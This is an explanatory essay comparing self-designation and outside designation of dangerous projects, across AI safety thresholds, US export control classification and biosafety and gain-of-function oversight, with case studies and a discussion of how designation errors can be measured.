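# Who should decide which AI projects count as dangerous: developers or outside authorities

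## What it means to designate an AI project as dangerous

Designation is the decision that a particular project, product or model belongs to a class that some set of rules treats as dangerous. Exporters, biologists and officials who handle state secrets have made such decisions for decades, and AI companies and governments now make them too. Dangerous AI models are subject to strict rules, such as tighter security around their files or outside testing before release. When a company trains a new model, the question is who decides whether those rules apply to it.

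The decision to designate an AI project as dangerous has parts, and different people can be responsible for them, so naming either the developer or an outside authority as the decider is too coarse. Self-designation means that whoever builds, sells or studies the system decides, while outside designation leaves the decision to a body that does none of these things, usually a government agency.

### Writing, applying and reviewing

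Someone has to write the criterion for counting a project as dangerous. Someone has to apply it to each project by running the required tests or counts and declaring a result. Someone may also have the power to review that result by auditing it, hearing an appeal, or replacing it (an override). A person who complains that AI companies regulate themselves could be objecting to their role in any of these steps, and the remedy depends on which one.

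| Power | With the developer | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criterion | OpenAI sets the danger levels in its own safety policy | European Union legislators set a limit on training computation |
| Applying it to a case | A company tests its own model and declares the result | The director of the US National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" |
| Reviewing the result | Company leaders check their own staff's analysis | Independent evaluators inspect the company's work |

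If either developers or outsiders can hold each power, there are eight possible arrangements, plus those in which they share a power. OpenAI's policy is close to full developer control. The company consults outside experts on its threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only people inside OpenAI approve them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also writes and applies its own thresholds, but it wants outsiders to do some of the reviewing. It announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

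Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is near the other end (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It tells US agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and leaves the determination to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers choose whether to give the government early access to a model, and the order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, but it sets out no way to appeal the determination. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected to "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* acknowledges that the secrecy has a purpose, since adversaries who knew the test could work out which attacks the government can detect.

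Legislators can also change one of these powers without changing the others. While California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, was still a bill, its sponsors dropped two provisions in response to objections, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025). The first would have let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, so dropping it took part of the criterion-writing away from an agency. The second would have added a form of outside review, independent audits starting in 2030. Neither change concerned who applies the test to a given model.

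Experts give different answers about who should set danger thresholds and who should verify that a system has crossed them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, put 98 statements to 166 people from government, business, academia and civil society and scored their agreement from −2 to 2. Having AI companies alone set thresholds got the lowest score in the survey, −1.43. Governments alone scored −0.42, and panels of stakeholders 1.08. For verification, accredited third parties scored highest at 1.28, but state bodies (0.89) and the companies themselves (0.79) also got moderate support. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the statements about companies and governments setting thresholds contained the word "solely" and the ones about verification did not, and because "verify" can mean either applying the test or reviewing somebody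 else's application of it.

### What the criteria measure

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous thing. Evaluators might ask a model to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well people do a task with and without its help. A success is good evidence that the model has the capability, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because another evaluator with better prompts or more time might have gotten the model to succeed.

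A capability threshold is a criterion based on what a model can do, such as give real help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI's policy has two levels. "High" covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" covers those that open a route with no precedent. Whoever applies the "High" level must decide what counts as a significant increase, and so partly sets the threshold.

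A compute threshold classifies AI models by the number of calculations used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single piece of arithmetic. Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* likens the total to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's law sets one ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Laws usually use compute to identify frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, while companies' own policies rely on capability thresholds, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. The NSA's test is an exception because it is a capability criterion adopted by a government, though it covers only hacking.

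*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. People ultimately care about risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Compute is a less direct measure of risk than capability, but a company can measure it easily and forecast it early in development. The paper therefore proposes using compute as a first filter and letting capability trigger the safety measures. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) likewise proposes using compute to flag models for notification and testing, with the test results helping to determine which precautions follow.

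Training compute has become a worse stand-in for danger since European legislators drafted the AI Act. At that time, pre-training, the first phase of training, took 90 to 99% of the total compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as generating artificial training data and further training in reasoning, and the rules often don't count the compute these methods use.

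### Errors of judgement and faults in the criterion

Under-designation means leaving a project out of the dangerous class when it belongs there, and over-designation means including a project that does not belong. Under-designation can expose the public to harm, while over-designation can keep a useful product from people who need it. "Belongs" has to mean "meets the criterion as written", because otherwise there is no way to distinguish these errors from flaws in the criterion itself. A company can apply a bad criterion perfectly and still leave a dangerous model exempt from the rules, and having an agency apply the same criterion would not change that result.

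Compute thresholds are an example. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from a disclosure by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. If one of those models could do serious damage, even a regulator with perfect information would have to classify it as not dangerous under a criterion based only on 10²⁶ operations.

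When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs "an acceptable starting point" that might miss some powerful models. Since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ instead, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, but it is uncertain how much the higher threshold misses. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

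A lower threshold can instead cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Many of those may be unremarkable by then, but a company that correctly reports one as above the threshold has not over-designated it. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who rely on compute must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would exempt more of the efficient but capable models that worry Anthropic, so a single threshold seems unlikely to solve both problems.

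Performance criteria can also miss dangerous systems. A definition based on general test scores will exclude a system that scores poorly overall but is dangerous in one narrow field, perhaps because of its training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) raises this possibility.

Someone who disputes a designation cannot tell whether the criterion or the judgement was wrong without reading the criterion, which is not always possible. In October 2026 the Trump administration had still not published its framework for AI models, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

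### Why error rates are hard to measure

It would help to know how often developers and agencies each get designations wrong, and in which direction. Designations based on compute thresholds can in principle be checked against the amount of compute used, although AI companies usually keep that figure secret for competitive reasons. For capability thresholds, the right answer is rarely known. Respondents to the survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed, with a score of 1.21, that the limits of existing evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and to assess. They agreed even more strongly (1.44) that companies may play down risks, but that score measures what experts expect rather than how many errors companies make. Later events do not reliably show whether a designation was right either, because a model that never helped with an attack may still have been able to, if the people who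 would have misused it lacked access or interest.

Researchers can study only the errors that come to light, and these are a skewed sample. A company that finds it has released a model without the required safeguards has broken a rule. It may report the error in the hope of leniency, or an inspector may catch it and fine it. Putting a harmless model under strict safeguards breaks no rule, so a company that does this has nothing to disclose or be fined for. Voluntary disclosures and penalties therefore reveal mostly under-designation.

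Appeals have the opposite bias, revealing over-designation more often than under-designation. A company bears the cost when an agency wrongly designates its product as dangerous, so it has reason to appeal. If the agency overlooks a dangerous product, the company that makes it has good reason to keep quiet, and the people the product might hurt seldom know about the decision. Where the rules provide no appeal, over-designation may also leave little record.

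In an invented example of how badly this can mislead, a company and an agency each rate the same 1,000 models, of which 100 meet the criterion. Each misses 10 of those 100 and wrongly includes 90 of the other 900, an error rate of 10% in both directions. Penalties and disclosures reveal the company's errors, and appeals reveal the agency's.

| Rater | Models wrongly left out | Of these, publicly known | Models wrongly included | Of these, publicly known |
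|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 5 | 90 | 1 |
| Agency | 10 | 1 | 90 | 30 |

The company and the agency were equally accurate, but anyone who relied on the public record would conclude that companies rate danger too low and agencies rate it too high. They would find five lenient errors by the company for each overcautious one, and thirty overcautious errors by the agency for each lenient one.

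Even the complete figures can be used both to criticize and to defend each rater. Half of the 180 models that each rater designated as dangerous were harmless, but each rater also cleared 90% of the harmless models. These two results will often occur together when few models are dangerous.

Comparing a company's ratings with an agency's, without knowing the right answers, gives a minimum number of errors but does not show who made them. If the criterion has a definite answer in each case, every disagreement contains exactly one error, so ten disagreements in a hundred cases mean at least ten errors. Either rater could have made all ten, or they could have made some each, and cases where both made the same mistake do not show up. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*, reported that the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from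 two of its models, and that the company complied while calling the rationale wrong. Outsiders could not tell from this disagreement alone which side had erred.

A better method is to have someone re-rate a random sample of both the models a rater cleared and those it designated, without knowing the earlier verdicts. This removes the slant but requires a large sample. In the invented example, each rater cleared 820 models, and a random hundred of those would include only about one that belonged on the list. Frontier AI models are few enough that a reviewer could re-rate all of them. The reviewer would still need a more reliable test than the first rater had, and for most dangerous capabilities it is unclear whether one exists.

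## Export control, where the exporter classifies its own product

Export classifications should be easier to check than ratings of AI models' capabilities, because many of the criteria are physical quantities, such as the power of a laser, that an official can remeasure. The United States still leaves most classification to exporters.

### How an exporter classifies a product

An exporter first works out which government department has jurisdiction over its product. The State Department controls weapons and other defense items, which it names in the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security, controls dual-use products, which have both civilian and military applications. State requires a licence for nearly every destination, while many products under Commerce need none for most countries, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's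 audit office, GAO.

If Commerce has jurisdiction over the product, the exporter looks for it in the Commerce Control List. The list has ten categories, such as electronics or marine equipment, and each category has five groups. An entry's code, its Export Control Classification Number, begins with its category and group. In 6A005, which covers certain lasers, the 6 stands for sensors and lasers, and the A stands for equipment. The exporter compares the product's specifications with those in the entry, then uses the entry to find out which destinations require a licence.

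If a product falls under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction but no entry on the Commerce Control List describes it, it goes into a residual class called EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations. According to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, EAR99 products don't need a licence in most situations. The exporter may still need one for an embargoed country, a restricted buyer or a prohibited use.

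An exporter can get a product's classification code from the manufacturer, work it out alone (self-classification), or ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for an official ruling. A company that asks for a ruling must propose an answer and justify it, or explain what stopped it from reaching one. The Bureau rules only on where the product belongs on Commerce's list, not on whether Commerce is the right department. A company that has picked the wrong department can therefore receive an official Commerce code for a product that the State Department controls.

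The exporter applies the criterion to its own product to determine whether the sale needs a licence. If it does, the government decides whether to grant one.

Encryption products get more supervision. Companies can classify the less sensitive ones themselves, but many must then send the government a report by 1 February of the following year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual self-classification* describes the report as a spreadsheet with twelve columns, including each product's name, manufacturer and classification number. One copy goes to the Bureau and another to an encryption coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters. Products that already have an official ruling are exempt, as are certain mass-market products (Braverman and Wong, 2024).

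For more sensitive encryption, such as tools for breaking into networks, the company has to submit a classification request. It can generally export after 30 days if the Bureau of Industry and Security has not objected, although the Bureau can pause the 30-day period while it gets more information. The annual report lets officials look for products that should have gone through this stricter process. It is less useful for finding companies that wrongly decided their products were not controlled at all, since those companies would have had no reason to file one.

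### Penalties and the "is informed" letter

Exporters who get a classification wrong and ship without a required licence can face heavy penalties. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists a maximum administrative fine of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, and the government can also bar a company from exporting. In 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for selling to a restricted company, but a Bureau official called the legal maximum insufficient, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

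The government can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without waiting for a violation or a change to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) explains that the letter specifies which products or activities it covers and how the Bureau will review applications. The requirement can apply to particular buyers or destinations, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. Ignoring the letter carries the same penalties as ignoring any other licence requirement.

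This is close to an override, because the company may have classified its product correctly and the letter makes it apply for a licence anyway. The power is fast and can address dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the list, but it doesn't bind competitors who sell something similar. It also involves fewer checks than a change to the list might. When Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter about its AI models in June 2026, no other agency reviewed it, and the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

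### What is known about exporters' mistakes

Photonics Industries, a laser manufacturer on Long Island, shipped 25 lasers to China in December 2014 and tried to ship eight more. The lasers emitted pulses measured in picoseconds, or trillionths of a second, and belonged under 6A005, so the company needed a licence. It had classified them as EAR99 without asking for an official ruling. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Charging Letter* (2021) described the error as "purportedly" a mistake. Officials had some reason for doubt, because Photonics had also told its shipping agent to declare Hong Kong as the final destination, though it knew the lasers were going to mainland China. The company said its customer had asked for this.

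Baker Botts' *Product Misclassification Results In Laser Manufacturer Settling With BIS* reports that Photonics settled for $350,000 in May 2021, more than six years after the shipments. The settlement covered five violations, including a later sale to a restricted Chinese university of a laser that really was EAR99. The penalty averaged $70,000 per violation, when the legal maximum was at least $311,562 for each. The case clearly shows a seller under-designating its product, but the false destination makes it an imperfect test of whether sellers can classify honestly and still get it wrong.

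Misclassification seems to be common among the export violations that companies voluntarily disclose. According to a law firm's post on JD Supra, Jae Shin, then acting head of the State Department's export control office, told a conference that the office had received nearly 600 voluntary disclosures in the previous year. The "vast majority" involved exports of improperly classified hardware or technical data. Commerce officials described many similar disclosures but, in this account, gave no number.

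The significance of six hundred disclosures depends on whether companies made ten thousand classifications that year or ten million. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often exporters classify their own products too strictly or too leniently. Rechecking a random sample of classifications could provide them, but the sample would have to include products labelled EAR99.

Some of the mistakes probably come from the list itself. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management of the Commerce Control List and Related Processes Should Be Improved* (2001) found that vague terms such as "specially designed" left exporters uncertain about what was controlled. Some entries referred readers to the State Department's list without showing where to look, and in two cases the inspectors could not find a matching item there. They warned that confused exporters might fail to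 apply for licences they needed. Commerce thought the terms were less ambiguous than the inspectors did, but it was already working on new definitions.

### Officials disagree about classifications too

An outside authority would be a good check on exporters if its own rulings were reliable. The best available evidence on this is old and comes from a small sample. For a review in 1999, the inspector general asked Defense Department analysts to re-examine 103 of Commerce's official classifications, all but three of them drawn at random. The analysts could not judge 20 because the files lacked documentation, and they disagreed with five of the other 83, or about 6%.

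In two of the five cases, Defense thought the product might belong on the State Department's stricter list, and Commerce disagreed. The other three disputes were over which Commerce code applied. Commerce gave way on one of them and kept its original answer on the other two. So the exercise doesn't show who was right in most of the disputes, and it didn't cover products that exporters classified without asking. Companies may ask for rulings mainly when a product is hard to classify, so the rate for ordinary products could be lower. But companies that ask are probably more careful than those that don't.

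Disagreement was much more common when the question was which department had jurisdiction. State decides these cases after hearing from Commerce and Defense. GAO examined 802 decisions State made between October 1997 and May 2001, and found that when Commerce and Defense both gave advice, their advice conflicted 35% of the time. Companies bring these cases because the answer is unclear, so the 35% figure doesn't show how often officials would disagree about a typical product. It does suggest that a difficult decision can still be difficult after it moves from a company to the government.

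Commerce was supposed to weigh economic interests along with security, while State put security and foreign policy first. Commerce could have asked the other two departments about doubtful products before ruling, but it referred only 40 of the 12,457 classification requests it completed in fiscal years 1998 to 2001. GAO identified 253 others that seemed to meet Commerce's own standard for referral. Of the 40 that Commerce referred, the departments agreed that 12 belonged to State and nine to Commerce, and most of the rest needed further review.

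GAO concluded that Commerce had wrongly classified several products that State controlled, including explosives detectors. Commerce's ruling on the detectors let one company export them to most countries without a licence. A competitor that had been going through State's slower process complained, and State then ruled that it had jurisdiction. Commerce denied that it had improperly classified any State-controlled items and said GAO had based its conclusions on erroneous facts. But it had already admitted making this kind of mistake in 1995, when it decided that a report on the crash of a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite needed no export licence, even though the report was under State's jurisdiction.

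In these cases, an outside authority classified products less strictly than it should have. A senior State official told GAO that the rulings might limit enforcement, because the companies had followed government directions. An official error can make enforcement harder than a private one would, because it gives the exporter a defence.

Official review is also slow. Commerce had 14 days to answer a classification request, but it took a median of 39. State took a median of 118 days to decide which department had jurisdiction over a product, and the product generally stayed under State's stricter rules in the meantime. One company told GAO that it could not compete for a significant contract in China while it waited more than a year for State's decision, which was that the product fell under Commerce's jurisdiction. State reached that conclusion in 36% of the cases it resolved. Not all of those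 products had been misclassified, because companies can also use the process to ask State to release a product from its list.

### Nvidia's chips and design to the limit

An exporter can also change the product so that it falls outside the criterion. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips used in AI. The rule applied only to chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. The data threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. Nvidia's A100 chip ran at exactly 600. Nvidia began offering Chinese customers the A800, a version that ran at 400.

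Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "meets the U.S. Government's clear test" and that users could not reprogram it to exceed the limit (Euronews, 2022). It later adapted a more powerful chip, the H100, in the same way and sold the Chinese version as the H800. Developers train large AI models on many chips that constantly exchange results, so slower connections hinder training somewhat. But each chip could still do as many calculations as had worried regulators. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* points out that the restrictions had never limited the performance of the individual processors sold to Chinese companies.

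Nvidia's designs were legal, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains. The Bureau came to believe that such chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it dropped the data exchange test that Nvidia had designed around. The restrictions now covered any chip that exceeded either the existing performance limit or a new limit on performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. Officials said the density limit would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

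Nvidia did not misclassify anything, so the fault was in the criterion rather than in who applied it. Self-classification may have let Nvidia move faster, because a company that applies a clear rule itself can redesign a product and start selling it without asking anyone. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800. Chinese customers could buy the chip for about a year before the government closed the gap in the rule.

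The 2023 rule also required companies to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security before exporting certain chips near the limits that were not fully restricted. This lets officials review products just below a threshold, which are the ones a company is most likely to have designed with the threshold in mind. An AI developer could similarly respond to a compute threshold by stopping training just short of it or by getting more capability out of each calculation.

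### Lists that covered too much

Export lists have also been too broad. In the early 1990s the State Department treated most strong encryption software as a munition. American companies could usually export only weakened versions, often with secret keys of no more than 40 bits. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using idle machines. Foreign companies sold stronger products, so buyers abroad could get what American companies were not allowed to sell them.

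President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's jurisdiction in November 1996, and the government lifted most of the remaining limits on ordinary products in 2000. Intelligence and police officials had defended the controls because weak encryption let them read the communications of criminals and foreign governments. Outsiders cannot measure how much intelligence the controls preserved, so they cannot show that the whole policy was a mistake. But the policy did put ordinary web browsers in the same legal class as weapons, and the government later decided this was unnecessary.

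Commercial satellites moved the other way, from Commerce to State, when the law changed in March 1999. "Related items" moved with them, but the two departments interpreted that phrase differently. State put 33 requests about space equipment on hold, and when GAO reported in 2002, most of them had been open since 1999. Four companies told GAO that they were exporting through State while they waited, and another was exporting through Commerce, on Commerce's advice. How strictly the government treated a product therefore depended partly on which department its maker had asked.

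The Economist reported in 2008 that American manufacturers' share of the commercial satellite market had fallen from 83% before the transfer to 50%. Critics blamed the rule, and European manufacturers advertised satellites free of American parts so that customers could avoid the licences. But the telecommunications industry also slumped after 2000, and European companies might have become stronger competitors anyway. Market share also depends on whether one counts satellites or revenue, and a few large orders can change it a lot, because the world buys only a few dozen big commercial satellites in a typical year. American companies probably lost some sales because of the controls, but the drop of 33 percentage points doesn't measure how many. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites back to Commerce's list.

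In both cases an exporter who treated the product as controlled was applying the criterion correctly. The list defined the class too broadly, and an individual company could do little about that except lobby. A list can also become too broad when it is updated late. The inspector general found in 2001 that Commerce took from six months to over a year to update its list after international agreements changed. Commerce was also still controlling some items on national security grounds after the main international agreement on dual-use goods had stopped covering them, and it may have been requiring licences without the authority to do so.

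### Export lists that name AI

In January 2025 Commerce added the weights of certain AI models to its list under a new entry, 4E091. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and someone needs them to run a copy of the model. The entry applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose weights the developer had not published.

The entry also had an exemption that would cover more models as published models improved. A developer's model was exempt if training it took less computation than would be needed to train a model as capable as the best published one. Capability was judged by an average of widely used benchmarks. The reasoning resembles the argument about encryption, that there is little point in restricting an American product if foreigners can download something as good. Developers could classify their own models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security offered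 to confirm that a model was exempt. Classifying a model would have been harder than classifying a laser, because a company can count the operations it used but would have to estimate how many another model of a given ability would need. That estimate could depend on which benchmarks the company chose.

Because the exemption relied on average scores, it could also have covered a model that was dangerous in one narrow field. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so no one could find out how well the system worked. The paragraph about classifying AI models was still in the Bureau's online copy of the regulations in July 2026.

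In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it doesn't cover giving foreigners access through a website, app or programming interface. It also exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but the draft would do little about foreigners who misuse a restricted model over the internet. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), so officials will see individual cases before they finish writing the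 criteria.

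## Biosafety, where the researcher proposes and a committee decides

An American exporter can usually classify a product and ship it without asking anyone. An American biologist who wants to alter a pathogen also makes the first classification, but before most experiments that carry a risk of disease can start, a committee at the biologist's institution must approve them. The main rules are the NIH Guidelines, issued by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and they bind the institutions it funds.

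### Risk groups and biosafety levels

A risk group describes an organism, while a biosafety level describes the precautions people take when working with it. Both run from 1 to 4.

| Number | Risk group: what the organism does | Biosafety level: how people work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doesn't make healthy adults ill | Open bench, basic hygiene |
| 2 | Causes disease that is rarely serious | Restricted access, safety cabinets for procedures that make droplets |
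| 3 | Causes serious or lethal disease that may be treatable | Sealed rooms with inward airflow |
| 4 | Causes serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment | Full-body suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets |

The two numbers often match, which is why people confuse them. HIV is in risk group 3, but hospital laboratories test blood for it at level 2, and scientists move to level 3 when they grow it in large amounts. Anyone can look up a risk group in a published list, but choosing the level for an experiment takes judgement, because it depends on the quantity of the organism, the procedures and the effect of any added genes. Genetic changes can also make the parent organism's risk group a poor guide. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether risk groups were still useful as a baseline when researchers modify the organism.

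AI companies later modelled their own safety levels on biosafety levels.

### How an experiment gets its level

The lead researcher initially assesses what containment the work needs and sends the assessment to the institutional biosafety committee. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Members can't vote on their own projects. The committee can raise the proposed level, but it needs NIH's approval to lower the level the Guidelines prescribe.

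The September 2025 minutes of a committee that oversees NIH's own laboratories (NIH, 2025) include a project on iron chaperones, proteins that deliver iron inside cells. The project used an adeno-associated virus, a small virus that researchers often use to carry genes into cells, to study these proteins in mice. The entry cites two parts of section III-D of the Guidelines, which covers experiments that need the committee's approval before they begin. One part is on viruses in cell cultures and the other is on live animals. The biosafety officer had given the project preliminary approval since the last meeting, and it replaced two older registrations that the committee had already reviewed.

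A less risky experiment could have started as soon as the researcher notified the committee, and many kinds are exempt. Very few experiments go to the federal government. If the mouse project had involved cloning the gene for a toxin that kills at less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight, NIH would have had to approve it too. The NIH director must also approve some experiments that make a microbe resistant to a drug doctors use against it.

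Committee review falls between self-designation and outside designation. The members didn't design the experiment, but most work for the institution that wants the grant. Since June 2025 NIH has expected institutions to post committee meeting minutes online, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* (2026), so outsiders can now see more of what committees approve.

In August 2026, NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines. According to a comparison table from NIH (2026), the draft would have committees also review work with unmodified human pathogens, but would let a single member approve some lower-risk projects on a committee's behalf. NIH would also give up some of its authority over requests for lower containment, ruling on first requests involving risk groups 3 and 4 and leaving group 2 to the committees. The draft was still under consideration in late November.

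### Federal screens for research that makes pathogens more dangerous

A biosafety committee mostly decides how to contain an experiment. The federal government took up the question of whether some experiments should be done at all after two teams altered H5N1 bird flu in 2011 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Research that gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities is called gain-of-function research. In October 2014 the government paused funding for such studies on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. According to CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*, the pause applied to work that would make these viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals by respiratory droplets.

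A review framework replaced the pause in 2017. NIH staff were supposed to look for proposals "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen was one that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them severely ill. NIH referred these proposals to a committee at its parent department, Health and Human Services, and the committee advised on whether to fund them.

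A policy issued in May 2024 required researchers to make the first decision by checking their own projects against its criteria. A review body at their institution then confirmed the result, and the funding department reviewed projects in the most dangerous category. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized federal oversight as too weak, gave the policy an A minus in a report by Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

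The 2024 policy barely took effect. Its start date was 6 May 2025 (COGR, 2025). President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292 the day before, and on 7 May NIH's *Implementation Update* said that the order superseded NIH's version of the policy. The order called for a replacement within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without one. The new policy came out on 20 July 2026.

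The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The ban covers research that is capable of causing significant harm to society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. Research that merely "could potentially" lead to such an outcome can still get funding after a review.

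The lead researcher first decides whether a proposal meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the institution certifies the proposal, and the funding agency looks for dangerous projects that the researcher and the institution missed. A single government-wide review body then examines the potential cases and makes a recommendation, but the agency makes the final funding decision. Researchers who knowingly give a false "no" can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

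The review body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations at random each year. These audits could show how often people wrongly clear their own work, which nobody has measured for export control. But there is no minimum, so the body could audit none and still comply.

The policy deliberately moved from lists of organisms to a judgement about risk, so it is harder to predict how people will apply it. Lipsitch said the results could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

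Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to publish guidance. Later that month, Harvard Medical School still listed the policy as a future change and was telling researchers to watch for guidance. The suspensions under the 2025 order last until both the guidance and the review body are in place, so in practice researchers are working under the order while they wait for the policy.

### Projects that the screens missed or left out

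NIH referred very few projects under the 2017 framework. When GAO reported on it in January 2023, the department had reviewed three in about five years. GAO found that nobody had set a standard for "reasonably anticipated", so staff could interpret the phrase differently. As a result, the department could not be sure it was seeing every project it should.

Defenders of the framework replied that the definition was meant to be narrow. Most research on pathogens could not plausibly start a pandemic, and the framework excluded work such as collecting natural strains and developing vaccines. NIH was right to refer only three projects if no others qualified. GAO criticized the process but did not reassess the proposals that NIH had not referred, so its report doesn't show how many NIH missed.

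Even when officials review a project, they may depend on what the researcher tells them. In 2016, during the funding pause, NIH managers flagged coronavirus experiments that EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, planned to do with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The managers and a review committee then decided the pause did not apply, relying largely on EcoHealth's own assurances, according to emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group that has criticized this research, but the emails are NIH's own.

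EcoHealth argued that its bat viruses differed from SARS and had not been shown to cause disease in people. NIH accepted this on the condition that EcoHealth would stop and report if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth said it had reported the result in 2018. An outside authority had formally made the designation, but it relied on the researchers' account and on their reporting any result that would change its decision.

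A dispute at Boston University in October 2022 was partly about which existing virus a new one should be compared with. Researchers there had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed eight of ten mice of a highly susceptible breed, while Omicron killed none. Officials at the NIH institute that funded some of the team's work said the researchers had not told them about the experiment, which the officials would have wanted to discuss beforehand.

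The university answered that the early strain had killed every mouse, so the hybrid was less deadly than the virus it came from. It also said that university money had paid for the experiments and that NIH grants had only helped develop tools. Its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, which took place at biosafety level 3. Whether the university classified the project as less dangerous than it was depends on which parent strain is the right comparison, and the 2017 framework didn't specify one. The 2026 policy addresses the funding argument by requiring institutions that receive federal life sciences money to look for dangerous research paid for by others and report it every year.

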